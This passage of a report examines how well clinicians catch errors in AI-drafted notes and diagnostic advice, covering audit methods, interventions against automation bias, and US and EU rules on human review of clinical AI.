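Amoei and colleagues have no hospital data of their own and say they know of no published table of this kind for a hospital's own cases. Chanda and colleagues' dermatology experiment is a real example from outside a hospital. Before seeing the AI's answers, the physicians got 215 of 736 answers wrong, and the AI got 92 wrong on the same cases. If the errors were unrelated, both would have been wrong on about 27 answers, but both were wrong on 44. Each physician gave 16 answers, so the 44 shared errors aren't independent pieces of evidence.

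A practical problem with the audit is that it needs many cases. The paper suggests rejecting a model if the double-fault rate is above, for example, 1.2 times what unrelated errors would produce. If the confidence interval includes that threshold, the hospital has to review more cases or restrict how it uses the model. By the paper's calculation, a clinician and model whose errors were unrelated would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. With 1,000 cases, chance would produce seven shared errors, but the hospital would have to find about two or fewer to be confident that the rate was under the threshold.

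Few hospitals could have experts establish the right answer in 20,000 cases, and any that did would need to repeat the work after every major update. A looser threshold would make the audit more realistic. An audit of 1,000 cases might still reveal a very large overlap, such as the one in the example, where the interval for the double-fault rate runs from 0.9% to 2.5%.

The overlap between the model's errors and the clinician's can also grow after adoption, even if the model becomes more accurate. Suppose an update cuts the model's errors from 75 to 50, but the number in cases the clinician also gets wrong rises from 15 to 25. Amoei and colleagues call this "complementarity drift".

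The order in which the clinician and the model answer also matters. In one trial cited in the paper, researchers looked back at a sample of 58 cases. The model's answer included every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. An earlier answer can therefore influence a model much as it can influence a nurse, and the model's agreement is then weak evidence that the clinician was right.

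The audit suits diagnoses better than visit notes, because a clinician who uses an AI scribe doesn't write an unaided note for comparison. For notes, a hospital could have two people review the same drafts separately and count the errors that both miss.

### What the available measures miss

Hospitals already have several figures that might indicate how well clinicians review AI output, but some approximate the interception rate much more closely than others.

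| Measure | What a hospital can learn from it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-off rate | Which outputs nobody has approved | Whether anyone checked the approved ones |
| Review time | Which reviews were too short for a full reading | What the clinician did in a longer one |
| Edits | Which passages someone changed | Whether the change fixed an error, and any errors in unchanged text |
| Overrides | How often clinicians reject advice | Whether they were right to reject or accept it |
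| Audit against the source | Errors in the draft and in the signed version | Errors that the auditor also overlooks |
| Seeded errors | What share of known errors reviewers correct | Types of error that nobody planted |

Review times are most useful when they are very short. Nobody reads a 300-word note in ten seconds, so a team with many ten-second sign-offs has a problem. Edits are harder to interpret because physicians in the Davis pilot varied widely in how much they rewrote.

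Override rates are just as ambiguous. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. The paper lists five reasons for an override, although people usually attribute such figures to bad alerts or tired clinicians. The clinician may have information about the patient that the software lacks, or may disagree with the advice. Or the clinician may agree but have no time to act that day, have to follow a local protocol, or lack the skill or confidence to carry out the advice.

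They illustrate this with three imaginary clinicians who receive the same sound recommendation to start a heart-failure drug. An experienced doctor checks the patient's kidney function and potassium, then accepts it. A nurse practitioner who has never started the drug refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. The third clinician accepts it out of habit, as she accepts 95% of all recommendations. The log shows two acceptances and one override, although only the experienced doctor assessed the recommendation.

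If the software is right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer would accept 95% of its output, so a 95% acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. Singh and colleagues work for a company, Altitude, and developed their framework during its work with clinicians. They have not yet reported whether the framework can distinguish between the reasons for overrides in practice.

### Auditing signed notes against the source

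In a retrospective audit, the auditor checks a sample of drafts and their signed versions against the recording or another source, then counts the errors in the drafts and how many remain after sign-off. This gives the interception rate directly, as long as the hospital has kept the recordings and drafts. The sample must include unedited notes, or the audit will miss many of the errors that nobody noticed.

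Checking only the signed notes takes less work, but the number of surviving errors depends on the quality of the drafts as well as the review. This method also needs a large sample. If an auditor checks 100 signed notes from the hypothetical 10% team, there is about a one in six chance of finding no errors. For the 90% team, that chance is 57%, so an audit of this size could find no errors in either team's notes.

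Measuring an interception rate requires an even larger sample, because only 2% of the drafts contain an error. To find 20 errors, the auditor would have to examine about 1,000 drafts, which would take 167 hours at ten minutes each. A hospital can't use the vendor's error rate instead, because AI tools may perform differently in different hospitals. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside evaluation of the widely used Epic Sepsis Model that found low sensitivity and a risk of many unnecessary alerts.

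Auditors miss errors too, and shared blind spots matter as much in an audit as they do in review. Suppose a team checks every draft and corrects 16 of 20 errors. An auditor with the same blind spots as the team will find the 16 corrected errors but none of the remaining four, and will report an interception rate of 100%.

A second auditor working separately can help estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose the first auditor finds 15 errors, the second finds 12, and 10 errors are on both lists. The second auditor found two-thirds of the errors that the first did. If the second also found two-thirds of all errors, the total is 12 ÷ ⅔ = 18, one more than the 17 they found between them. This again assumes that their misses are unrelated. If some errors are hard for both auditors to find, 18 is too low.

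The auditors also need fixed rules for what counts as an error, because Fox and colleagues got very different totals for the same notes with strict and lenient instructions. If the audit compares teams, it would help if the auditors didn't know which team had signed each note.

*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* (2026) recommends that hospitals measure consequential errors in AI-drafted notes, along with the total time for documentation and review. For summaries of patients' charts, it recommends measuring faithfulness to the source and omissions of high-risk information. These are better targets than a count of all errors, but serious errors are rarer, so measuring them requires an even larger sample. Amoei and colleagues point out that if 1% of cases involve serious harm, a hospital needs about 1,000 cases to expect ten such events.

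### Seeded errors and small samples

A seeded error is an error that someone deliberately places in material under review, with safeguards so that it can't affect a patient. Because the hospital knows where the errors are, it doesn't have to search hundreds of correct drafts to find a few wrong ones.

The result can still be very uncertain. If a team catches 24 of 30 seeded errors, its interception rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 90%. The team could therefore be missing anywhere from about 10% to 37% of errors. It would need around 250 seeded errors to narrow the interval to about five percentage points either side.

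Comparing teams is harder. If another team catches 18 of 30, the difference is 20 percentage points, but the interval for that difference runs from about −3 to 41, so the second team could be far worse or no worse. The uncertainty is even greater if three doctors did most of the reviewing.

The rate also applies only to the errors someone chose to plant. Clinicians catch some types far more often than others, as in the children's emergency department, so a hospital could raise or lower the rate by changing the mix. It would do better to base the mix on errors found in its own audits and report the rate for each type separately.

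Planting errors can also change how reviewers behave. Thirty planted errors in 1,000 drafts would more than double the number of errors in the earlier example, and reviewers tend to catch more when errors are common. Staff who know about the test may also check more carefully than usual. A hospital could keep errors rare by spreading the planted ones over many months, as Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe did with their extra mammograms, but it would wait longer for a result.

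No single measure covers everything, so a hospital with limited staff would probably do best to combine one that takes little staff time with a more direct one. The hospital could use very short review times to pick out teams that need attention, then compare a random sample of notes from every team with the recordings. Seeded errors would be most useful for testing whether reviewers catch dangerous mistakes that are too rare to turn up in that sample.

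### What hospitals monitor after deployment

Little published evidence suggests that hospitals measure any of this routinely. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch. Yesil doesn't name the review, so readers can't check its selection criteria or its definition of "formal". The title also overstates the finding, because a hospital may monitor a tool without describing the arrangement in a paper.

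Published guidance has the same gap. Evans (2026) reviewed 32 frameworks for developing and evaluating decision-support software that learns from data. Nine made no recommendations about involving health professionals, and none of the 32 suggested involving them in monitoring a product once it was on the market.

El Arab and colleagues examined 25 reviews of clinical AI published up to February 2026. The reviews consistently recommended monitoring after deployment but agreed little on what to measure, what result should prompt action or what the action should be. Evidence from systems in routine use was sparse. El Arab and colleagues acknowledge that the reviews may draw on many of the same studies, so their agreement isn't 25 separate confirmations. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) had already described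 the evidence on monitoring methods as sparse and varied, and little seems to have changed since.

Surveys and individual deployments both suggest gaps in how hospitals test and monitor AI tools. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports that in 2022, before AI scribes became common, about a quarter of American hospitals used AI imaging tools cleared by the US regulator, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* (2026) applied a readiness checklist retrospectively to two AI deployments. At launch, the paperwork for purchasing and information governance was more complete than staff preparation, local testing, or plans for monitoring the tool and deciding when to stop using it. Two deployments can't represent a health service, and the study didn't test whether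 different raters would score them alike.

Researchers studying AI scribes have often measured outcomes other than accuracy. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) cites a trial with 20 clinicians and 8,527 consultations that measured documentation time and burnout, but not whether the notes were accurate or complete. A larger trial, with 238 physicians and two products, found occasional inaccuracies but had no systematic way to describe or resolve them. A hospital can learn from these trials whether clinicians save time, but not whether they do so by checking the notes less.

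Some hospitals do monitor their tools. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) covers imaging AI at six hospitals. At the Montreal Heart Institute, one model uses X-ray images of the heart's arteries to estimate how much blood the heart pumps with each beat. The hospital first ran it in silent mode, where clinicians don't see the results, then displayed the results and monitored their use. Silent mode is a good time to measure the AI's error rate because the AI can't yet influence clinicians' diagnoses, but it can't show how well clinicians will review the results once they see them.

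According to the same paper, recent guidance calls on hospitals, after launch, to record when clinicians agree with the AI, when they correct it and what happens to patients. Patient outcomes are the hardest of these to collect and the most useful, because agreement is easy to misread. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which concerns AI coaching between therapy sessions, treats growing agreement between automated and human evaluations as one sign that oversight is improving a system. Amoei and colleagues warn against trying to maximise agreement, since both sides may be wrong. Radiologists' growing agreement with the lung-clot tool described earlier is also hard to interpret without knowing which patients had clots.

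## Attempts to make review catch more errors

If clinicians miss too many AI errors, a hospital can change how they review the output or reduce how much they have to review. Researchers have tested some of these remedies on doctors, with mixed results, while others are still proposals.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing is a procedure that makes the reviewer think before accepting advice. In the usual version, the software hides the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded a judgment, so the reviewer's first look is an independent check. If the two answers conflict, at least one is wrong. A review in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, described in Bihorac's *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (2026), recommends that reviewers work in this order and that developers build it into their software.

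Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested the timing of AI advice with 48 German-speaking participants, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The researchers said the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its answers so that it was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each sound. The other half classified the sound first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

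Few participants noticed the decline. Six mentioned it unprompted afterwards, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed. Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last.

In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. There were only two possible answers and the AI's was always wrong, so these percentages are also the rates at which participants intercepted its errors.

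Cognitive forcing did not produce the benefit the researchers had predicted, but the experiment is too weak to conclude that judging first does harm. The pattern across all four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but the published averages and standard deviations for the last block alone give a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 27 points for the difference, which includes zero. The last block had a second fault, because the researchers had paired each sound with the picture of a different recording.

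### Why an independent judgment may not help

Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's answer stops an error only if the judgment is right and the reviewer keeps it. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, when the AI was wrong, only about half of the physicians' first answers were right, and the physicians gave up about a third of those after seeing the AI's answer.

Nearly half of the heart-sound participants had no professional experience, and on average participants rated their own ability at 3 out of 5. Even so, the judge-first group's unaided accuracy held steady. In the last three blocks it was higher than accuracy with the AI, so these participants often gave up a correct answer.

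Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the participants blamed themselves for the disagreements. Their confidence in their own classifications fell sooner than their trust in the AI, which they believed to be 96% accurate. If a doctor hears a normal heart, sees "abnormal" on the screen and can't tell which is right, they can reasonably follow the source with the better reputation. Work experience made no difference to the results, but only 11 participants were experienced physicians.

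A larger experiment gives more support to having reviewers form their own judgment before they see the AI's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. Physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, especially if it came with an explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians, whose accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong.

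Deferring less to the AI doesn't always improve decisions, because doctors can also reject good advice. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 American physicians, found that those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on written cases, while those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that chance could explain. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The AI alone scored 87%, so physicians who stayed closer to its answers tended to do better. Having reviewers judge first is most useful when they know the subject well and the AI is wrong fairly often.

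The drawback is that someone has to do the task unaided every time. Urbanside's radiologists already worked this way, but doing so for a visit note would use up much of the time the AI scribe saves.

Working unaided might also preserve skill, which a short experiment can't measure. Bihorac describes a trial with medical students in China that partly supports this. One group used an AI that prompted them to explain their reasoning and gave no answers. A week after losing access to it, 24.6% of them solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of students whose AI had given answers on request. Students who had worked with no AI did worst, at 9%. The test was a single case, so the ranking may not hold for other cases.

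### A traffic light for doubtful advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later study by the team that ran the *NEJM AI* trial of wrong ChatGPT advice, tested a way to direct physicians' attention to such advice. Seventy-two physicians who had trained in using AI diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

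Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw a colour-coded rating for each recommendation and, as a reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes, its accuracy on standard medical tests. According to the trial's registration, three language models rated their confidence in each recommendation. The colour was red if their average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

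The physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. This is an average over all six cases, so it doesn't show how much the nudge affected responses to flawed advice and how much it affected responses to sound advice. If it made no difference on the three sound recommendations, the gain on the three flawed ones was about 15 points. That gain would be larger if red or orange signals also discouraged some physicians from following sound advice, and smaller if green signals encouraged them to accept it.

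The trial tested the accuracy reminder and the colours together, so it can't show which of them worked. The colours gave physicians much more than a reminder to be careful, because they showed how three models (GPT-5.1 itself and one each from Anthropic and Google) rated each case. Those models may also be better at detecting errors planted by a researcher than errors that language models tend to share.

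A signal like this would be less informative on a ward, where fewer recommendations are wrong than in a trial. Suppose it turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. In a trial where half the recommendations are wrong, 89% of red signals mark a wrong recommendation. If 2% are wrong, 1,000 recommendations produce 16 correct red signals and 98 false alarms, so 14% of red signals are correct. Clinicians who see about six false alarms for every correct signal may start ignoring it, as they do with medication alerts.

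People can also overlook a flag that is always right, as some physicians did when they signed dictated notes that still contained blanks the transcriptionists had marked.

### Links to sources, explanations and automated checks

A scribe or summary tool can link each statement to the passage of the recording or patient record it came from, so that the reviewer can check it with one click instead of searching. This should help, because people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. But the case for links rests more on this reasoning than on measurements of how many extra errors clinicians catch.

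Links from the AI's claims to their sources would expose some errors immediately. Bihorac describes one of the errors planted in the *NEJM AI* trial. A woman had drooping eyelids and antibodies that pointed to myasthenia gravis, a treatable cause of muscle weakness. The AI said she had ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited a muscle test. The case included no such test, so a link to it would have had nothing to open.

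Links are less useful for catching a misread abbreviation such as "OD", because the linked entry does contain "OD". They are no use for catching omissions, because a sentence missing from the draft has no link. A tool could list important passages of the recording that the draft doesn't use, but somebody would have to read that list as well.

Explaining an AI's output to clinicians has not consistently improved safety. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found that explanations increased clinicians' trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. More trust helps only when the AI is right. Only six studies measured safety: two found an improvement, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. The kind of explanation may matter, since Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that showing physicians a language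 model's reasoning for a diagnosis helped them correct its errors.

Software can also check a draft before a clinician sees it, comparing every sentence with the transcript without fatigue. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a language model graded AI answers to patients' questions about surgery, and its grades were close to physicians' grades. The paper warns that the judge may favour text like its own, may make the same errors as the model it checks, and may lead people to trust its grades too much. An AI reviewer's results also depend on its instructions. Fox and colleagues' reviewer upheld far more suspected errors under lenient instructions than under strict ones, so a hospital would have to choose between missing errors and handling a large number of queries.

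### More time, or less to check

Protecting time for review is the most obvious remedy, but the evidence for it is indirect. AHRQ says people over-rely on automation more under time pressure and heavy workloads. It also says clinicians may have to review less carefully to get the relief the tools are meant to provide. If a hospital buys an AI scribe to save five minutes a visit and careful review takes three, the saving falls to two minutes.

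The two invented wards described earlier give a rough idea of how much time it takes to catch more errors. The ward that allowed three minutes per draft spent 250 more minutes a week on review than the ward that allowed 30 seconds, and caught two more serious errors. That is about two hours of clinicians' time per extra error caught, which seems worthwhile when the error is a blood thinner continued by mistake before an operation. If the drafts had a tenth as many errors, catching each extra one would take about 20 hours.

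Hospitals can reduce the effort that review takes by matching it to risk. *From Algorithm to Bedside* proposes three zones. Green uses, such as patient leaflets and chart summaries, need only ordinary professional review. Yellow uses, including diagnostic suggestions, draft messages to patients and medication summaries, need local testing, mandatory human review, audit trails and error reporting. Hospitals should avoid red uses, such as autonomous prescribing, unless they have formal evidence and governance.

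The zones help a hospital decide which tools to worry about, but they give little guidance on which sentences a clinician should check. A chart summary is green even if it leaves out an allergy. For yellow uses, one of the main safeguards is mandatory human review, which some teams reduce to a click. A more specific rule might require clinicians to compare every dose, allergy and follow-up instruction with the source, whatever the kind of document. A hospital could use seeded errors to test whether its clinicians follow the rule.

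### Dividing the work between people and AI

Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a physician at Scripps Research, think radiology should stop having people and AI do the same task together. Radiologists are "stuck between distrust and dependence", Rajpurkar says in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). Their editorial proposes three arrangements:

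- The AI does an early part of the work, such as summarising the patient's history, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- The radiologist interprets the scan, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- The AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and they share the rest.

Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes to test these arrangements. Only the last one clearly reduces the number of outputs that need review. In the others, somebody still has to notice if the patient history written by the AI leaves out an earlier cancer or its report names the wrong lung.

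The strongest evidence for dividing work comes from MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. In the AI group, the software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, with the AI's marks available as support. About 90% of examinations had a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. This means roughly 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, which accounts for the 44% fall in reading workload.

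*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises the latest results, which are favourable. Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers (6.4 versus 5.0 per 1,000, as given earlier) without a significant rise in false positives. There were 12% fewer interval cancers, which surface between screening rounds, though chance could explain that difference. Sensitivity was significantly higher, by 6.7 percentage points, and specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

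The design may work partly because it directs the second reader to the examinations most likely to show cancer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of Norwegian screening data, found that the version of the software used in MASAI gave the top score to 87% of the cancers that screening had found. If about six women in 1,000 have such a cancer, and a tenth of examinations get the top score, roughly one in 20 of those examinations contains a cancer, compared with one in 170 across the whole group. Readers miss fewer cancers when cancers are more common, so the second reading might also be more effective. But the software gave the top score to only 45% of interval cancers, so a lower score does not rule out cancer.

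In the MASAI trial, a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, and the AI replaced most of the second readings. The trial can't separate the effect of the AI's sorting of mammograms from the effect of its marks, or show how often radiologists rejected a wrong mark.

In the ScreenTrustCAD study, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a set threshold, the case went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This design keeps both readings independent of the AI but saves no reading time.

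Google's researchers simulated replacing the second reader with AI on past mammograms from five British screening services. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that reading time fell by 32% and cancer detection rose by 17.7% in the simulation. When the researchers ran the software at 12 live sites, without letting it affect care, the images differed enough from the earlier ones that they had to reset its threshold. A service that replaces human readings with AI therefore needs someone to watch for such shifts, since fewer radiologists could notice them.

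### The argument for removing the reviewer

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the *JAMA* essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, physicians who correct it are likely to make the results worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some, and maybe many, clinical workflows by 2030.

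Reviewers fix some of an AI's errors, but they also overrule some of its correct answers. Suppose an AI is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases and reviewers correct 30% of those errors, or six. If they also replace 1% of the 980 correct answers with wrong ones, they add almost ten errors and leave patients worse off overall. If the AI were wrong in 200 cases, the same reviewers would fix 60 errors and add eight.

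In Chanda's results, the AI was right on 644 of 736 answers (87.5%), and the physicians who had seen its answers were right on 608 (82.6%). They avoided 31 of its errors but gave a wrong answer 67 times when the AI was right. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, the AI was also more accurate (90%) than the people using it (81%).

*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, which found that combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. Emanuel and his co-authors attribute the worse results to experts' tendency to distrust algorithms and to the loss of skill that comes from relying on them. They acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases and that language models can still behave unpredictably.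 One co-author, Neal Khosla, runs the healthcare company Curai Health, and another, Vinod Khosla, has invested in it and in OpenAI. In *Insights from Anjana Sharma, MD, MAS*, Sharma asks whether there could be a stronger conflict of interest.

Robert Wachter, a physician whose book argues that AI-aided doctors will provide the best care, conceded that AI will often outperform doctors when it has well-chosen facts, and that doctors may sometimes hinder it. But he argued that patients usually don't know which facts matter. An Oxford study found that AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case than when it had a prepared summary.

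Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler replied in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026). They wrote that the laypeople in the Oxford study were passing on someone else's symptoms, and that a real patient with the worst headache of their life would say so. They also cited a study of 461 real visits in which an AI questioned patients online and recommended treatment. The physicians had access to the AI's recommendations and saw the patients themselves, yet their own recommendations were rated worse. This is better evidence than a simulation, but some physicians may not have read the AI's recommendations, rather than reviewing and rejecting them.

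In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects to the measure of success, citing a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics where AI support improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed. A better score on a step of care may not make patients healthier. John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that performing a diagnostic test isn't the same as practising medicine. Whyte may be right, but his point doesn't address the narrower claim that doctors do harm when they overrule a better diagnosis.

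The cost of false alarms also matters when nobody reviews the AI's output. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* used a model based on estimates rather than a trial. In the model, AI alone missed the fewest cancers but produced many more false positives and higher costs, and AI-assisted reading was the best value.

The *JAMA* argument is strongest for diagnosis and choice of treatment, where the doctor and the AI work from the same facts. It is much weaker for visit notes, because the doctor can have information the scribe lacked. A doctor who restores a missing "null" or adds an examination finding that nobody spoke aloud will rarely make the note worse.

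### Which remedies would narrow the gap between teams

Improving only the checks people already make can widen the gap between teams. Suppose one team checks 90% of its drafts, another checks 10%, and both correct 80% of the errors in the drafts they check. If clearer links raised that 80% to 90%, the share of all errors corrected would rise from 72% to 81% in the first team and from 8% to 9% in the second. If the second team instead checked half its drafts, with no better links, it would correct 40% of its errors.

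| Remedy | Evidence so far | Likely effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI | Randomised experiments with mixed results | Narrows it only if the weaker team makes a real judgment |
| Confidence signals | One randomised trial with written cases, showing a gain | Narrows it until people learn to ignore them |
| Links to sources | Mainly argument | Mostly helps teams that already check |
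| Automated check of the draft | Grades close to physicians' in one task | Narrows it if the errors are fixed before review |
| Protected review time | Indirect | Narrows it if the weaker team is short of time |
| Effort matched to risk | Proposal for text, large trial for mammograms | Narrows it if software assigns the work |
| AI working alone on some cases | Experiments on diagnosis, few in real care | Removes it for those cases, along with the human check |

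An automated check that removed half the errors before anyone saw the drafts would halve the errors that get through in both teams, without changing their habits. The careless team would have the larger absolute drop, from 18.4 errors per 1,000 drafts to 9.2, but it would still let through over three times as many as the careful team.

MASAI's sorting has a similar advantage, because the software decides which mammograms get a second reader and a hurried department can't skip that step unnoticed. Cognitive forcing is easier to evade, because a clinician can type "normal" just to reveal the AI's answer, much as the Sydney nurses completed required double-checks that were almost never independent. Links are even easier to evade because nobody has to click them.

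Protected time would most help a team that wants to check the output but doesn't have time to. A team that no longer believes the software makes mistakes may spend the extra time on other work. It probably needs to see errors it has already signed off on before it will use the time to look for more.

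## What the rules require and who is held responsible

A rule on human review can require a clinician to approve the AI's output, require that the clinician be able to check it, or require that the review catch errors. In the earlier example, two teams signed every draft, but one checked 90% of them and the other 10%. Both teams meet the first requirement and may meet the second, since people who are able to check a draft don't always do it. Only the third requirement distinguishes the teams, and few current rules include anything similar.

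### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, sets special duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many AI tools sold as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the maker to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be "enabled" to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system.

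These requirements cover what reviewers must be able to do. A clear display, an override button and a warning about over-reliance would do much to meet them, but reviewers who know about over-reliance may still trust the AI too much. The physicians in Qazi's trial had spent 20 hours learning about AI and still did badly when its advice was wrong. Article 26 of the Act also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article specifies what share of errors those people must catch.

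The Act is stricter about one use, remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. EU lawmakers did not extend this rule to medicine. Doing so might not have achieved much by itself, because the Sydney hospital had a similar rule for medicines and only 1% of its required checks were independent.

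Article 14 does not yet apply to any medical AI. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems include software for triaging emergency patients. For AI in products such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. An AI scribe that only drafts notes may not count as a medical device, in which case Article 14 may never cover it.

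Regulators will also have trouble testing for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional methods can't easily handle a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can press a stop button to see whether it works, but has no equally simple test of whether a radiologist is still aware of automation bias at the end of a shift.

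### When the chance to review exempts the software

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check software's advice helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software as a medical device. A 2016 law excludes decision-support software that meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information of a kind clinicians already use, and must support a professional's decision without directing it. The maker must also intend the software to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

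The tools that mark lung nodules and mammograms fail the first criterion, so they are devices no matter how well radiologists check their output. A sepsis alarm is a device partly because the FDA thinks a clinician facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for the alarm. The guidance says automation bias increases in such situations.

The FDA therefore recognises that review takes time, but it considers how urgent the decision is, not how busy the clinician is. Software that suggests treatments for chronic back pain could meet the fourth criterion even in a clinic that allows 30 seconds to read the suggestions. The guidance recommends telling the clinician what data the software needs, how its developers built and tested it, and what is missing or unusual in this patient's data. Clinicians need that information to check the output properly, but the maker can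 supply all of it even if nobody reads it.

At an FDA town hall in March 2026, someone asked what usability evidence would show that professionals can adequately review a product's advice. According to the transcript, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the agency had no specific recommendations but may ask for such evidence if it doubts that a product qualifies. Language models can also qualify if they sufficiently enable independent review.

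The FDA also doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for some software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is a program that summarises a radiologist's findings and adds a specific diagnosis, which a professional should review, revise and finalise. The FDA relies on that review, but the maker doesn't have to show the agency how many errors the review catches. The guidance is not binding, although the four criteria are law.

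### Voluntary guidance for hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published joint guidance on 17 September 2025. CHAI (2025) presents it as a basis for hospitals' internal governance of AI. *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations*, in Becker's Hospital Review, lists governance structures, ongoing quality monitoring and voluntary reporting of AI safety problems among the guidance's elements.

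Quality monitoring is closer to the third requirement than anything in Article 14 or the FDA's criteria, because a hospital that monitors quality could discover that errors are getting past its reviewers. It also gives this task to the hospital instead of the individual clinician. But a hospital could monitor only the software's accuracy and never measure how well reviewers check its output. The guidance is also non-binding, according to *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues.

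### Two state laws that leave "review" undefined

California's AB 3030 requires clinics and hospitals to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their health and to explain how to reach a human. Neither duty applies if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The law defines eight terms, including "artificial intelligence" and "physician's office", but does not define "reviewed" (AGORA, *California Assembly Bill 3030 (2024)*, 2024).

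In Biro's simulation, 15 of 20 physicians didn't flag the reply that missed a child's ketoacidosis. If a real clinic in California sent such a reply after a quick read, it could argue that the exemption applied. The parent would then receive bad advice with no notice that AI had drafted it and no instructions for contacting someone. A nominal review would leave this parent worse off than no review, because an unreviewed message must carry both. A legal commentary on LexBlog similarly warns that review under the law could become a rubber stamp that gives patients false security.

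The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, which took effect on 1 September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes if they review all records created with it in a way consistent with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell patients they use it. Because review is a condition of diagnostic use, it is unclear whether the requirement covers an AI scribe that only writes down what people said.

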